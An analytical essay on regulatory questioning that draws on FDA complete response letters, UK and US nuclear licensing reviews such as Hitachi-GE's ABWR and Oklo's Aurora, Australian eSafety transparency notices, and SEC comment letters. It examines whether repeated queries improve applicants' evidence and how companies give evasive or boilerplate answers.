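Sacks and colleagues examined applications first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012 for drugs whose active ingredient had not been sold in the United States before. The researchers could read the FDA's internal reviews as well as its letters. They left out biological medicines, diagnostic products and seven applications that companies withdrew before the FDA acted.

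The FDA approved 151 of the remaining 302 drugs on the first review. Companies resubmitted 87 of the other 151 by June 2013, and the FDA approved 55 of these on the second review, 13 on the third and three on later reviews. The median delay for these 71 drugs was 435 days from the first letter, and the longest was six and a half years.

In many cases the FDA could not judge the drug from the application. For 24 drugs, the right dose was unclear. For 20, the trials measured an outcome, such as a change in a laboratory value, that did not show a meaningful benefit to patients. Eleven companies had tested their drug on people unlike those who would take it. But another 20 drugs beat a placebo and still seemed worse than existing treatments, which is a fault in the drug that rewriting the application cannot fix.

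An application's chance of recovery depended heavily on the type of deficiency. The figures in this table are calculated from the totals in Sacks et al.

| Serious deficiencies at the first review | Drugs | Later approved |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing or labelling only | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Both safety and efficacy | 41 | 13 (32%) |
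| All | 151 | 71 (47%) |

This pattern is some evidence that the FDA's questions were substantive. If companies could win approval by rewording their arguments, doubts about efficacy should have been almost as easy to overcome as doubts about a label. Also, in the trials of 11 of the drugs, more patients died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of the 11 during the study period.

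The safety row is harder to interpret. Sacks and colleagues point out that a company can sometimes answer a safety concern with a warning on the label or a programme to manage the risk. Doctors then know more about the danger, but the company may not have learned anything new about it.

The 47% figure is also probably a little low, because a company that received its letter in early 2013 had only a few months to resubmit before the study ended. FDA reviewers classified the deficiencies by consensus, so they were judging their own agency's letters.

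### Newer counts

Almost a quarter of the novel drugs approved in 2024 needed more than one review cycle, compared with 32% (71 of 222) in the older study. First applications may have improved, but the mix of drugs also affects this share. In the older study, 68% of drugs with priority review passed at the first attempt, compared with 40% of the rest, so a year with more priority drugs will look better even if companies prepare their applications no more carefully. The 2024 figure and the 32% also leave out drugs that never won approval. The consultancy Avalere, cited in Eglovitch (2025), *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, found that 37% of drugs and biological medicines received a letter in the 2018–2022 funding cycle.

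The letters that the FDA published in July 2025 make manufacturing problems look like a more common reason for failure than they are. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) counted 150 letters out of 202 that raised problems with quality or manufacturing. But all 202 letters concerned products that the FDA later approved, and manufacturing problems are the easiest to fix, so they are overrepresented in this group. A letter can also raise a manufacturing problem alongside a more serious one.

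Counting the problems raised in each round of letters shows which ones persist. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications, many for generics, under a scheme to supply HIV drugs to poorer countries. Ninety-five applications received a first letter, 42 of those received a second, 20 a third and eight a fourth. After each of the first three letters, therefore, between 40% and 48% of the applications that had received it received another. Doubts about whether the body absorbed a generic the same way as the original drug came up 18 times in first letters and only three times in second letters. Problems with factory inspections came up 24 times in the 95 first letters and 18 times in the 42 second letters, so they became relatively more common. An applicant can settle doubts about absorption with one good study, but a factory has to pass its next inspection,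 which may find new problems.

### One drug after its letter

Elamipretide is a treatment for Barth syndrome, a very rare inherited disease that weakens the heart and muscles. The manufacturer, Stealth BioTherapeutics, tested it in a placebo-controlled trial with 12 patients. The drug did no better than placebo on the trial's two main measures, walking distance and fatigue. Some patients then took the drug for much longer in an extension without a placebo group, and their results looked better.

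The FDA refused to approve Stealth's drug in May 2025. According to Citeline's *US FDA’s Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*, the agency said it would consider a different measure, the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee. That could support accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on limited evidence and confirm the benefit afterwards. Stealth resubmitted, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025.

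To address the main deficiency, the lack of convincing evidence of benefit, Stealth relied on knee-strength measurements from its existing trial rather than running a new one. The claim also changed. The approved label says that the drug improves muscle strength, and covers only patients who weigh at least 30 kilograms. The approval requires a later study that might settle whether the drug benefits patients.

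The second application was better in that its claim came closer to what the data could support. But the evidence that elamipretide helps patients in their daily lives was hardly stronger in September than in May. In a table of outcomes, elamipretide would count as a success for the letter, alongside drugs whose makers spent three years on a new trial. Stealth's chief executive, Reenie McCarthy, complained that a refusal letter was a confusing and inefficient way to announce that the FDA might accept another measure. She has a point, since the FDA could have raised the idea during the review.

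Other companies have tried similar routes with less certain prospects. Saol Therapeutics, which cannot run another trial in the very rare disease its drug targets, planned to answer the FDA's letter with new analyses of its existing data. Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?* reported that PTC Therapeutics withdrew its application for Translarna, a muscular dystrophy drug, after 12 years of trying.

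### Other reasons why an approval can follow a letter

Companies choose whether to resubmit, which affects the approval rate among resubmitted drugs. In the study by Sacks and colleagues, the FDA approved 71 of the 87 resubmitted drugs, or 82%, but only 47% of all the drugs that had failed to win approval at first. If the makers of the other 64 gave up because their drugs did not work, the success rate among resubmissions would be high even if the letters had not improved any application. Persuading a company to abandon a bad drug is useful, but it is different from getting a better safety argument.

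Withdrawals before a decision can hide failures. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new substances that Health Canada considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. Health Canada approved 257 and formally turned down only two submissions. In 11 other cases, the company withdrew after the regulator had found deficiencies that would have prevented approval, so counting only formal refusals would miss most of the failures. Withdrawals make less difference to the American figures. Counting all seven early withdrawals that Sacks and colleagues excluded as failures would raise the first-cycle failure rate only from 50% to 51%.

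Comparing applications by their number of review cycles can also mislead. *A Retrospective Analysis of Applications for Registration of Generic Medicines* found that in Zimbabwe, approved applications had gone through a median of three review cycles and refused ones through two. The third cycle may have helped, but the difference could also arise because companies with good products kept answering while the others stopped.

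The standard can also change between decisions. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) describes an internal FDA memo about a diabetes drug. The acting head of the drug centre wrote in the memo that his predecessor had repeatedly overruled career scientists to block an approval, without documenting evidence for her decisions. If the FDA approves a drug after a change like this, the company may have done nothing to improve its application. The FDA also used a different standard in its second review of elamipretide than in its first, although it said so openly.

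Sometimes the letter contains a new question. The biotechnology company Replimune said that the FDA had not raised the problems cited in its letter at the mid-cycle or late-cycle reviews, and Capricor said it had not been told of any problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drugmakers Wrestle With FDA Oversight of Rare Disease Treatments*. These are the companies' own accounts, but if they are right, the FDA failed to tell the applicants what mattered in earlier rounds, and earlier questions could have produced some of the improvement that follows a letter.

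### What a fair comparison would need

A better study would start with every application submitted in a given period, including those that companies later withdrew, and follow each for the same length of time. Researchers who look only at failed applications cannot tell how they differ from approved ones. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* acknowledges this limit in its analysis of European refusals and withdrawals.

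For each deficiency, the researchers would record whether the company replied with a new study, a new analysis of old data, a changed label, or only a new argument. Experts who did not know the FDA's decision would then judge how well the evidence supported the claim before and after the reply. For elamipretide, they would have to score the new claim about muscle strength separately from the old claims about walking and fatigue, or switching to an easier claim would look like better evidence.

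That would show whether applications improved, but not whether the letters caused the improvement, because companies keep running trials anyway. A comparison group would help. The FDA could choose at random which refused applicants get an extra meeting to discuss the letter, then see whose resubmissions were stronger. Researchers could also compare similar drugs that happened to go to stricter and more lenient review teams.

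Safety after approval would be the most convincing measure, but withdrawals for safety reasons are too rare to compare. Of the 222 drugs that won approval in the study by Sacks and colleagues, only one later left the market for safety reasons. To detect a drop of half in that rate, researchers would need about 10,000 drugs in each group, which would take centuries at the pace of those years, about 25 applications a year. New label warnings are more common and would be a more practical measure, although regulators watch some drugs more closely than others, which could affect how many warnings each drug receives.

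### What companies told the public about their letters

For most of this period, the FDA kept the letters secret if it had not approved the drug, so the public learned of a refusal mainly from the company. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 separate statements of what was wrong. RAPS reported that the press releases matched 93 of them (14%), including 30 of the 191 about efficacy and 22 of the 150 about safety.

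The companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and 21% of the releases contained nothing that matched the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). In seven letters the FDA pointed to higher death rates among patients on the drug, but only one press release mentioned this, as the medical news site AJMC noted.

The 14% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a press release is short and leaving out a minor point about packaging misleads nobody. The omitted deaths are much harder to excuse. Companies were more open about demands for a new trial, which investors care about most. Of the 32 letters that called for one, 19 had a matching statement in the press release.

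Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to start a review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* examined 103 such letters and found that companies disclosed 16% of the letters and 5% of the reasons for refusal.

### Publishing the letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also favoured publication but decided against it. In *An Incomplete Response*, published in Life Science Leader, Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, writes that Gottlieb blamed the staff time needed to remove confidential material rather than industry objections.

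In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters, but all of them concerned products that it had later approved, and most were already public in the approval files. It went further in September, when it published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. It argued that this would let other developers avoid the same mistakes and give investors the full context. *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, warned that shareholders and enforcement agencies could now check a company's statements against the letter.

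In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The petition complained that the agency had left confidential details in published letters and given companies too small a role in redacting them (*FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It asked for notice before publication. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, said in a talk that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and the law on how agencies act (reported by Eglovitch in *Expert*, 2026). The FDA says that the Freedom of Information Act, drug law and its disclosure regulations give it the authority to publish the letters.

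The petition's examples of supposedly confidential material included the elamipretide letter. Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* replied that none of the examples made sense. The policy analyst Adam Kroetsch argues in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* (2026) that the letters contain advice that could prevent failed trials at other companies. This is plausible for choices companies make before a trial, such as the dose or the main measure of benefit. Applicants can also learn from published letters which phrases satisfy reviewers, but they cannot copy another company's trial results.

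The FDA stopped releasing letters in April, and its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech in July. Days later, on 10 July, the FDA posted 14 more letters, and the department then said the pause was over. Meanwhile, BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the government planned to strengthen the legal basis for the releases through a proposed rule on "proactive disclosure", due in October. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again by 12 November.

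Even if the FDA reliably published its letters, outsiders would see its objections but not the companies' replies. When the FDA approves a drug, it also publishes its reviews, and a careful reader can sometimes work out from them what the company changed. If a company abandons its application, its reply usually remains unpublished.

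## What do nuclear regulators do when answers stay inadequate?

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its serious objections, the developers' plans for answering them, and its reasons for accepting the answers, so outsiders can follow its questioning more closely than the FDA's. British nuclear licensing is also a close model for regulation based on safety cases, because an operator must submit a safety case before it can build a reactor, and ONR usually spends years questioning the design first.

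The UK's Generic Design Assessment examines a reactor design before anyone has applied to build it on a particular site. The process is voluntary, but the government expects designers to use it. In September 2026 the government told regulators to begin assessing another design, the Xe-100, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which means it does not intend to reassess what it has accepted. Permission to build comes later, because the operator still needs a site licence and ONR's consent to start construction. But a developer that fails the assessment will struggle to find anyone willing to pay for the reactor.

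### Queries, observations and issues

*New Nuclear Power Plants* (ONR, 2019) defines three grades for ONR's questions. A Regulatory Query is a request for clarification or more information and does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. ONR raises a Regulatory Observation when it finds a possible shortfall that the developer must do new work to resolve. It raises a Regulatory Issue when it finds a serious shortfall that could prevent it from accepting the design.

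If the developer does not answer a query satisfactorily, ONR can escalate it to an observation or an issue. If the problem is serious enough, ONR can start at one of these higher grades. For each observation or issue, the developer must write a resolution plan that sets out the work it will do and how long that will take.

The table shows how often ONR and the environmental regulators used each grade in their completed assessments of two reactors, the UK ABWR and the UK HPR1000. The Japanese company Hitachi-GE submitted the first, and a Chinese and French partnership submitted the second. The figures come from ONR's *Summary of the GDA Assessment of Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy, Ltd.’s UK ABWR* (2017) and *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022).

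| | UK ABWR, 2013–2017 | UK HPR1000, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Queries | 1,519 | 1,774 |
| Regulatory Observations | 82 | 60 |
| Regulatory Issues | 2 | 0 |
| Technical meetings | More than 800 | More than 900 |

Observations were rare enough to stand out, at about one for every 19 queries in the first assessment and one for every 30 in the second. The UK HPR1000's lower counts of observations and issues do not prove that it was the better design. ONR also ended that assessment with 243 "assessment findings" for the future operator to resolve. *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (ONR, 2024) warns against comparing designs by their number of findings, because some matter much more than others.

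### An observation that took three years to close

One of the UK ABWR's two issues began as an observation about its source term, the types and amounts of radioactive material in the plant. Engineers need these figures to design shielding, plan for waste and estimate workers' radiation doses. At first Hitachi-GE relied on a report summarising industry experience up to 1973, which did not account for the new reactor's materials or water chemistry.

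On 28 April 2014 the regulators issued an observation with numbered actions. In the revised text, ONR's *Source Terms* (2015), Action 1 was for Hitachi-GE to define the source term for every normal operating state, including radioactivity deposited inside the pipes. Action 2 was for it to justify the figures and show that its lines of evidence were independent of one another.

Hitachi-GE answered both actions on schedule in January 2015, but the answers were poor. They consisted almost entirely of theoretical calculations and used no measurements from working reactors. The regulators explained the problems in meetings, in a letter in March and in further advice that spring.

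On 2 June the regulators escalated the matter to an issue. ONR's *Definition and Justification for the Radioactive Source Terms in UK ABWR* (2015) gives seven reasons. For example, Hitachi-GE had defined an "average" source term that left out some of the changes expected during operation, had offered no evidence for its figures on deposited radioactivity, and had not connected the source term to the rest of the safety case. The regulators kept their request the same and gave the company 13 days to agree a resolution plan.

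Hitachi-GE then started again. In *Assessment of the responses to RI-ABWR-0001* (2016), ONR's inspector calls the new answers "completely different" from the old ones in scope, content and approach. The company based its figures on operating data from existing reactors where it could, and gave both a realistic estimate and a cautious upper one. The inspector sent 38 more queries containing 116 questions, and compared the results with an independent estimate that ONR had commissioned from the consultancy Studsvik.

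ONR's inspector recommended closing the issue in November 2016, but the original observation stayed open until 3 April 2017 because it also included actions on how the company would keep radioactivity low. Even then, questions about cobalt alloys and surface treatments remained. ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation* (2017) moves these two questions to another observation, which it identifies by number, so they stayed on the record.

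This is unusually good evidence that repeated questioning can improve a safety argument, because ONR describes the answers before and after, and its request hardly changed. How much the escalation contributed is less clear, because the regulators also held a three-day workshop to explain what they wanted. Hitachi-GE might have produced the same answers after the workshop alone.

### How Oklo's application failed

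Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 2020 to build and run a very small reactor, the Aurora, in Idaho. The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022. Its letter, *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), describes its exchanges with Oklo and gives their dates.

The application had large gaps from the start. Normally the NRC would have listed them and waited up to six months before accepting the application for review. Instead it accepted the application in June 2020 under a new two-step process. In the first step, which it expected to take five months, Oklo would supply the missing information on four topics, and the NRC would then plan the full review.

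Two of the topics were never settled. One was the maximum credible accident, the worst accident Oklo considered believable. The other was which equipment counted as safety-related and so had to meet the strictest requirements. Oklo said the Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. If this was right, much of the usual review would be unnecessary, so the NRC wanted to know how Oklo reached this conclusion.

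| What the NRC sent | What Oklo supplied | What the NRC concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Letter naming four topics, June 2020 | Presentations at public meetings, August 2020 | They repeated concepts from the application |
| Written questions, September 2020 | Written answers, 30 October 2020 | They helped staff understand the design but were not enough to plan a review |
| Letter on the remaining gaps, November 2020 | Two general reports on its methods, July 2021 | They described concepts, not methods that someone else could repeat |
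| List of eight gaps in the reports, August 2021 | Revised reports, October 2021 | They contained no new substantive information |

There were therefore four rounds, although Oklo answered the first in person. In December 2020, Oklo asked the NRC to pause the review and stop preparing questions, and the next documents arrived seven months later. The NRC held three more meetings in September 2021 to explain the eight gaps, and warned Oklo that some of its planned revisions looked inadequate. For instance, one report did not specify the conditions under which its method could be used, and Oklo proposed to fix this by adding a requirement for an approved quality assurance programme. The NRC replied that this would not give a user enough information to apply the method.

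The rule the NRC cited allows it to deny an application if the applicant fails to respond to a request within 30 days or another stated period. Oklo had responded to the written questions, so the NRC in effect treated answers without the necessary content as a failure to respond. It did not determine whether the Aurora was safe. Oklo could demand a hearing or apply again, but the NRC said it would not accept another incomplete application.

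Oklo told World Nuclear News, in *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, that the NRC had never before accepted an application for an advanced reactor and that everyone involved still had a lot to learn. Oklo said it could build on the application to supply more information. Its point about learning is partly fair, because the NRC had invented the two-step process and accepted an application that it knew was incomplete. But the NRC had told Oklo repeatedly what was missing. Oklo had also taken part in a trial of an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyse, a method the NRC later endorsed, but then used its own method instead.

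Energy Central's *NRC Denies OKLO’s Application for a License* reported that Oklo planned to resubmit. In July 2025, Oklo announced that the NRC had completed a readiness assessment of the first part of a new application.

### What the questions cost

The UK ABWR assessment took ONR more than 20,000 inspector days, and Hitachi-GE paid about £34 million towards ONR's costs. This averages roughly £21,000 and 12 inspector days for each of the 1,603 queries, observations and issues. These averages overstate what ONR used on each question, because its inspectors also had to assess more than 6,000 documents. They also exclude what Hitachi-GE spent on its answers. The company later abandoned its plan to build the reactor in Wales, so nobody has been able to check the new source term against a working UK ABWR.

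Answers can also lead to expensive design changes. The UK HPR1000's developers made 95 modifications as a result of work during the assessment. After assessing another reactor, the UK EPR, ONR reviewed some of the resulting changes and concluded that they were proportionate on balance, although it was judging its own demands.

American companies have complained for years about the NRC's requests for additional information, the equivalent of ONR's queries. A single request can take several rounds of answers. In an NRC log for GE Hitachi's application to renew its American ABWR certificate, one question from September 2014 has three answers, the last from August 2015.

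In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the complaints. The applicants it interviewed were generally satisfied, but some said that NRC staff did not always follow their own guidance. The NRC was also checking whether staff followed the guidance, in *Internal Audit of Request for Additional Information Process* (2017), which sampled requests from April to December 2016. Applicants' satisfaction is weak evidence that the questions were good, because applicants may prefer reviewers who ask very little.

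The NRC's reforms are meant to filter out unnecessary questions. NRC managers told reviewers to draft their safety evaluation "with holes" before sending any requests, so that each request would supply something the evaluation lacked. They also told senior staff to pay more attention to second-round requests. These reforms make reviewers work out how an answer would affect the decision before they ask for it but, like the FDA's format for deficiencies, do not help with a hazard that the reviewer has overlooked.

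The NRC's instruction *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021) added a simpler type of request for cases where the applicant only needs to confirm information. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group, still wanted the NRC to modernise the process and try alternatives.

President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. According to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, the order contrasts the 133 reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 with its record since. It requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, half the time allowed for Oklo's application, and on whether an existing reactor may keep running within a year. It also caps the hourly fees the NRC can charge for a review. Henry and Ottaviani's model suggests that regulators ask for too much when somebody else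 pays. A cap would make the NRC bear part of the cost, but it could also discourage the NRC from asking a necessary question late in a review.

The deadlines can be extended only if the applicant is at fault, so the NRC will need to record clearly what it asked for and why an answer was inadequate. Otherwise an applicant could use up the 18 months with vague answers and then blame the NRC for the delay.

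The order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules, so it is too early to know whether reviews have become better or worse. But the order has already changed the agency's priorities. When government funding lapsed and the NRC stopped normal operations, work required by the order was among the activities it continued.

### Escalation and refusal

A developer with 1,519 queries to answer could easily give the difficult ones the same attention as the trivial ones. Its managers learn from an observation that a problem needs new work, and from an issue that the whole project is at risk. ONR publishes observations and issues, so investors and future customers can see them too. When ONR escalated its concerns about the source term, the trade press reported them within three weeks (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators raise issue with ABWR design*, 2015), along with Hitachi-GE's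 assurance that it could resolve them.

Escalation works less well if the regulator accepts promises in place of answers. ONR raised 14 observations about Holtec's SMR-300, a smaller reactor. World Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage* reported that, when the design cleared the stage, ONR said it was confident that Holtec's resolution plans would address the observations "if implemented effectively". Accepting plans is reasonable for an early design, provided ONR checks the work before anyone builds the reactor.

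Hitachi-GE and Oklo were also in different positions. ABWRs had run in Japan for years before the assessment, so Hitachi-GE could find operating data once it had a strong enough reason to look. Oklo had never built a reactor and may not have had the analysis the NRC wanted. More questions would not have produced it quickly. The NRC could refuse the application without showing that the Aurora was dangerous. The refusal ended its staff's work on the application and left Oklo to do the missing work before applying again.

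## What do evasive and boilerplate answers look like, and what reduces them?

An evasive answer avoids the question by leaving something out, substituting something else, changing the meaning of a word or using up time. A boilerplate answer is so general that any company could give it unchanged. Oklo answered the NRC's written questions, but its answers lacked the content the NRC needed, which made them evasive in effect, whatever the company intended.

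The NRC could refuse Oklo a licence, but Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, questions companies whose services are already in use, so it depends heavily on how well they answer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, is in a similar position when it reviews their annual reports. It has sent so many written questions that researchers can study the results statistically.

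### Seven kinds of evasive answer

The simplest evasion is to give no answer. In February 2023, eSafety sent legal notices to Twitter (now X), Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord, asking what they were doing about child sexual abuse on their services. X did not say how long it took to respond to reports of abuse or how it detected abuse in livestreams, according to Mobile World Live. Information Age reported that X failed to answer at least 14 questions adequately and left some blank.

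X also failed to properly answer how many safety staff it had. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, pointed out that anyone with a basic payroll system would know this (City AM's *X fined for failing to reveal safeguards against child sexploitation*). A regulator often cannot tell whether a company has the information missing from its answer, but here the regulator could be almost certain that X did.

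Google gave eSafety generic answers to specific questions, and gave combined figures when eSafety had asked about particular services (InnovationAus' *Twitter fined, Google warned over eSafety reporting*). Combined answers can hide differences between services. In late 2024, for example, Google used tools to detect livestreamed abuse on YouTube but not in Google Meet's video calls, according to eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025). If Google had answered for all its services together, it could have truthfully said that it used such tools without revealing that Meet lacked them.

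A company can also redefine a term, as Boeing did when it described MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system. Cooley's *Cybersecurity Form 8-Ks* describes a milder and more debatable case. A company reported a cyberattack under the heading for "material" incidents, meaning those important to investors, but said only that the attack was not reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. When SEC staff asked whether the company had decided that the incident was material, it said it had. The company may have had a sound reason, since an attack can matter to investors in other ways, but its original report did not give one.

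A company can cite a policy or commitment instead of describing what it does. In 2023, Discord joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps lists of web addresses with known abuse material. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* notes that Discord still did not use such lists to block links in the first half of 2025. If eSafety had asked only about membership, a truthful answer would have sounded reassuring.

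Submitting a huge number of documents works as an evasion because readers tend to treat length as a sign of care. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper by Cazier, McMullin and Treu, examines 144 lawsuits in which American judges decided whether companies had adequately warned investors about risks. One judge, dismissing a suit against Motorola, noted that its warnings extended "beyond eight pages". Judges were less likely to find longer or less specific warnings inadequate, although the result for length was weaker once the researchers accounted for the topics covered. A reviewer with thousands of pages to read, rather than eight, will be even more tempted to judge by length.

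The last type is an unsupported claim of confidentiality. Companies can ask the SEC to keep parts of their filings secret, and the number of requests rose from about 540 in fiscal year 1992 to more than 1,000 in 1996. The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 1 (CF)* reports that these requests often lacked the information needed to evaluate them, so staff frequently sent deficiency letters. The rule for replies to SEC questions is looser, since a company need not justify its claim until somebody asks to see the material (Mondaq's *Practical suggestions for dealing with public availability of SEC comment letters*). A weak claim can therefore stand for years.

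### The warning to Google and the case against X

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, a company must answer a notice as far as it is capable of doing so. In eSafety's *Formal Warning* (3 October 2023), the Commissioner found that Google could have answered specific questions but had not answered them adequately. She told Google not to break the law again and did not fine it. The warning does not list the questions, so it does not show where eSafety draws the line between an adequate answer and a generic one.

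X received a fine of A$610,500 in September 2023 and did not pay. It asked a court to review the fine, and eSafety began its own proceedings, alleging that X had failed to answer certain questions or to answer them truthfully and accurately. The courts first had to decide whether X Corp. was bound by a notice addressed to Twitter, Inc., which merged into it a few weeks after receiving the notice. The Federal Court ruled in October 2024 that it was, and an appeal court agreed in July 2025.

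In 2026, X admitted the breach and agreed to pay a penalty of A$650,000 (eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*) and A$100,000 towards the Commissioner's legal costs (The Nightly's *X Corp fined $650k for failing to respond to eSafety Commissioner notice*). The judge said a large company should pay close to the maximum, A$687,500, so that the penalty was not just a cost of doing business.

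It seems to have been, since after three years of litigation the penalty was only A$39,500 more than the fine X had refused to pay. City AM reported in 2023 that the court could impose up to A$780,000 for each day of the breach. But X's lawyer told the court that eSafety did not allege the breach continued after 5 May 2023 (Newsday), and the final penalty was less than the maximum for a single day. The ruling that a company cannot escape a notice through a merger is probably more useful to eSafety than the penalty.

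### Did the repeated notices of 2024 to 2026 work?

In July 2024, eSafety required Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to report every six months for two years. It chose them partly because of the answers many of them had given earlier. When it published the first report in August 2025, Inman Grant said that many of the gaps eSafety had found in 2022 and 2023 remained (eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*). Apple had also not answered a required question about the number of abuse reports and its typical response time.

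eSafety could track each gap because it asked the same questions every six months. The third report came out on 14 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published 3rd transparency report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2026). The table traces some of the gaps across the three reports.

| Practice | June–Dec 2024 | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
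| Discord blocks links to known abuse material | No | No | Yes |
| Google checks for known abuse videos in Gmail and Chat | No | In development | Yes |
| Microsoft detects live abuse in Teams video calls | No | No | Yes |
| Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Snap and WhatsApp detect live abuse in video calls | No | No | No |
| Discord analyses language to detect sexual blackmail | Trial | Dropped | No |

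Snap also cut its moderators' median time to deal with a report of possible abuse from 90 minutes in the first period to 11 in the second.

So some companies' practices improved, but it is less clear that their answers did, because eSafety's summaries describe what the companies do without rating how fully they answer. Some answers were still vague in the third round. Discord, for example, said it had dropped its language tool because the results were not accurate enough and that it was still exploring options, but it gave no details of any work to improve the tool or bring it back (eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*).

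The third report also shows why a regulator should ask for numbers. Google added a way to report abuse within Google Messages, which appeared to close a gap that eSafety had criticised since 2022. But users had to complete a long, complicated form, and Google received no reports of child sexual abuse from Messages users worldwide during the period. The form was new, which may partly explain the lack of reports. Snap warned teenagers about messages from risky strangers, but only 0.30% of the Australian teenagers who saw a warning clicked to report or block the sender, while 99.64% went on to view the message.

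eSafety did not test the truth of every answer. It also cannot attribute all of the improvements to its questions, because binding industry codes and standards required companies to act against the same material, and there was no comparison group of similar platforms that received no notices.

### How companies respond to SEC comment letters

The SEC must review the filings of every listed company at least once every three years. If staff find something unclear or apparently wrong, they send a comment letter. The company replies, and the exchange continues until the staff are satisfied and close the review. At least 20 business days later, the SEC publishes both its letters and the replies (SEC's *Filing Review Process*), whereas the FDA publishes only its own side. A company that wants to sell new shares cannot proceed until the SEC declares its registration effective. Annual reports, which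 most of the research covers, need no such approval.

Between 2019 and 2023, more than 90% of SEC reviews ended after the agency sent one or two comment letters, according to Deloitte's *1.4 Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*. It sent an average of 1.4 letters per review, and the average review took 48 days. At the other extreme, the mortgage insurer Radian's review involved 33 letters over 396 days (Audit Analytics' *Longest comment letter conversations*).

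A long exchange can have causes other than evasion. *Reviewing the SEC's Review Process* (Cassell, Dreher and Myers, 2013) found that companies with low profits, complex businesses, weak governance or small auditors received more SEC comments and spent more on resolving them. Comments about accounting were especially costly, largely because disputes over how to classify items and estimate their fair value took longer to settle.

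Unclear answers did not seem to help companies. *The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a later study by Cassell, Cunningham and Lisic, which found that the SEC took longer to deal with less readable replies and that those reviews led to more corrections. The study accounted for the number of comments and the readability of the SEC's own letter, but companies with serious accounting problems may find it harder to write a clear reply.

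Several studies suggest that SEC comment letters improve what companies disclose. *SEC Comment Letters and Firm Disclosure* (Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson, 2017) found that companies' written disclosures became more transparent after a review. Companies that want to disclose more may do so anyway, so a change after a letter is only moderate evidence that the letter caused it.

Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies that received no SEC comment letter changed their descriptions of risks more in the following year if the SEC had commented on the risks described by their industry's leader, a close rival or many of their peers. To check whether the new text was boilerplate, they removed language common across the industry or the whole market and measured what was left. After a letter to the industry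 leader, other companies included more information specific to themselves.

The best-designed study, *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency* (2019), examines the SEC's decision to publish its comment letters. The SEC kept these letters private until 2004, when it unexpectedly announced that it would publish them. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, who summarise the study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, obtained the older letters through freedom-of-information requests and measured how strongly share prices reacted to earnings announcements in the 360 days before and after each review began. A stronger reaction suggests that investors find the figures more informative.

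The reaction was about 10% stronger after public reviews, so a surprise that used to move a share price by 2% would now move it by 2.2%. It did not clearly change after private reviews. The effect was larger for companies whose big investors watched them closely, which suggests that outside readers put pressure on managers. The comparison is strong because the new policy applied to every listed company and did not change the accounting rules. However, all the private reviews came before the public ones, so other changes in those years may account for some of the difference. Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021) describes another study of the same policy, which also found benefits for the SEC and shareholders.

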